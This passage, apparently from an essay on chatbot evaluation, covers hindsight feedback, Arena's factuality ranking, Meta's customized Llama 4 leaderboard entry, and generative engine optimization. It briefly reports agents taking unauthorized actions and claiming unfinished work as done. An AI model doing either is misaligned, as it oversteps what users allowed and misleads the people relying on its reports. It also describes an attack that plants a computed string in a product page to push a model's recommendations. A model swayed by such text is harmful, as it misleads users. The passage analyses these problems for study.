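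Asking users to rate advice after a simulated outcome works only if that outcome is realistic. In Williams and colleagues' study, simulated users who rated advice about smoking after acting on it had always enjoyed the result, so hindsight didn't protect them. Asking real people an hour after their first cigarette would do no better, so the rating has to be collected late enough for the harm to appear.

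Collecting feedback late also brings back the problems of long experiments. By the time a user knows whether it was right to leave a job, the developer has replaced the model several times, and the user's decision depended on much more than one reply. Hindsight feedback should therefore work best for advice with quick, checkable results, such as advice on purchases, bookings and repairs. It is also right in principle for decisions about health or relationships, but it is hard to use for them.

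### An independent check

Google kept its relevance raters because users click on low-quality pages. Chatbot developers have the same reason to keep a measure that doesn't depend on what users like. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

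In July 2026, Arena added a factuality check. It extracted more than two million claims from models' replies in about 170,000 comparisons and labeled whether credible online sources supported them. It then fitted the usual model of strengths to a mixture of votes and these labels, giving the labels a default weight of 25%. Arena expects that models that often get facts wrong will be unable to reach the top of this ranking, as will models that are accurate but unhelpful.

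The 25% is a choice, like Facebook's five points for an emoji. Factuality is an optional setting, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), so visitors see a ranking based on votes unless they change it. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists two later additions. The July addition relies further on predicted approval, ranking models with reward models trained on millions of users' votes. The October addition moves away from approval and checks agents for unauthorized actions, false attribution and claiming to have finished work that they haven't.

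This lesson carries over more easily than any other because a chatbot's work is often easier to check than a feed's recommendations. For example, a program can be run against tests, but no test can establish that a video was worth watching. Tests don't cover much of what people ask chatbots about, though, including the personal quarrels and health worries where users' approval is most misleading.

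### Writing for the chatbot

Chatbot developers respond to leaderboard rankings as publishers responded to content rankings. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard that it had customized to win votes, but released a different version to the public. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons users had voted on, added the public version and tightened its rules. Its correction for tone and emojis later lowered the customized version's rank.

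Site owners now also want to be cited by chatbots, which search the web, read several pages and cite some of them in their answers. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested ways to achieve this on 10,000 queries in *GEO*, short for generative engine optimization. They rewrote a page, left the competing pages alone and measured how much of the answer drew on the rewritten page. Adding statistics, quotations or references raised a page's visibility by up to 40%. Repeating keywords, an old way to rank higher in search engines, did little.

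These gains took visibility from other sites. Adding references more than doubled the visibility of pages that a search engine ranked fifth, while pages ranked first lost about 30% on average. If every site adopts the tactic, much of the advantage should disappear, as it did for Upworthy's headlines. Readers may be better off if the new statistics are accurate, but adding numbers makes a page more visible in the chatbot's answers whether or not they are true.

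Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) showed a cruder method in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*. They used a catalog of fictional coffee machines and added a specially computed string to one product's page. A language model asked for an affordable machine then often put that product first, even when its high price had previously kept it out of the recommendations. The string looks like nonsense to a person, but the method works without anyone reading it.

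Facebook and YouTube could detect clickbait partly by what people did after clicking. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot may never open the cited page, so the developer can't tell from their behavior that the page was unreliable. The developer has to judge sources by links, reputation and fact-checking instead, without the one signal that clickbait publishers found hard to fake.
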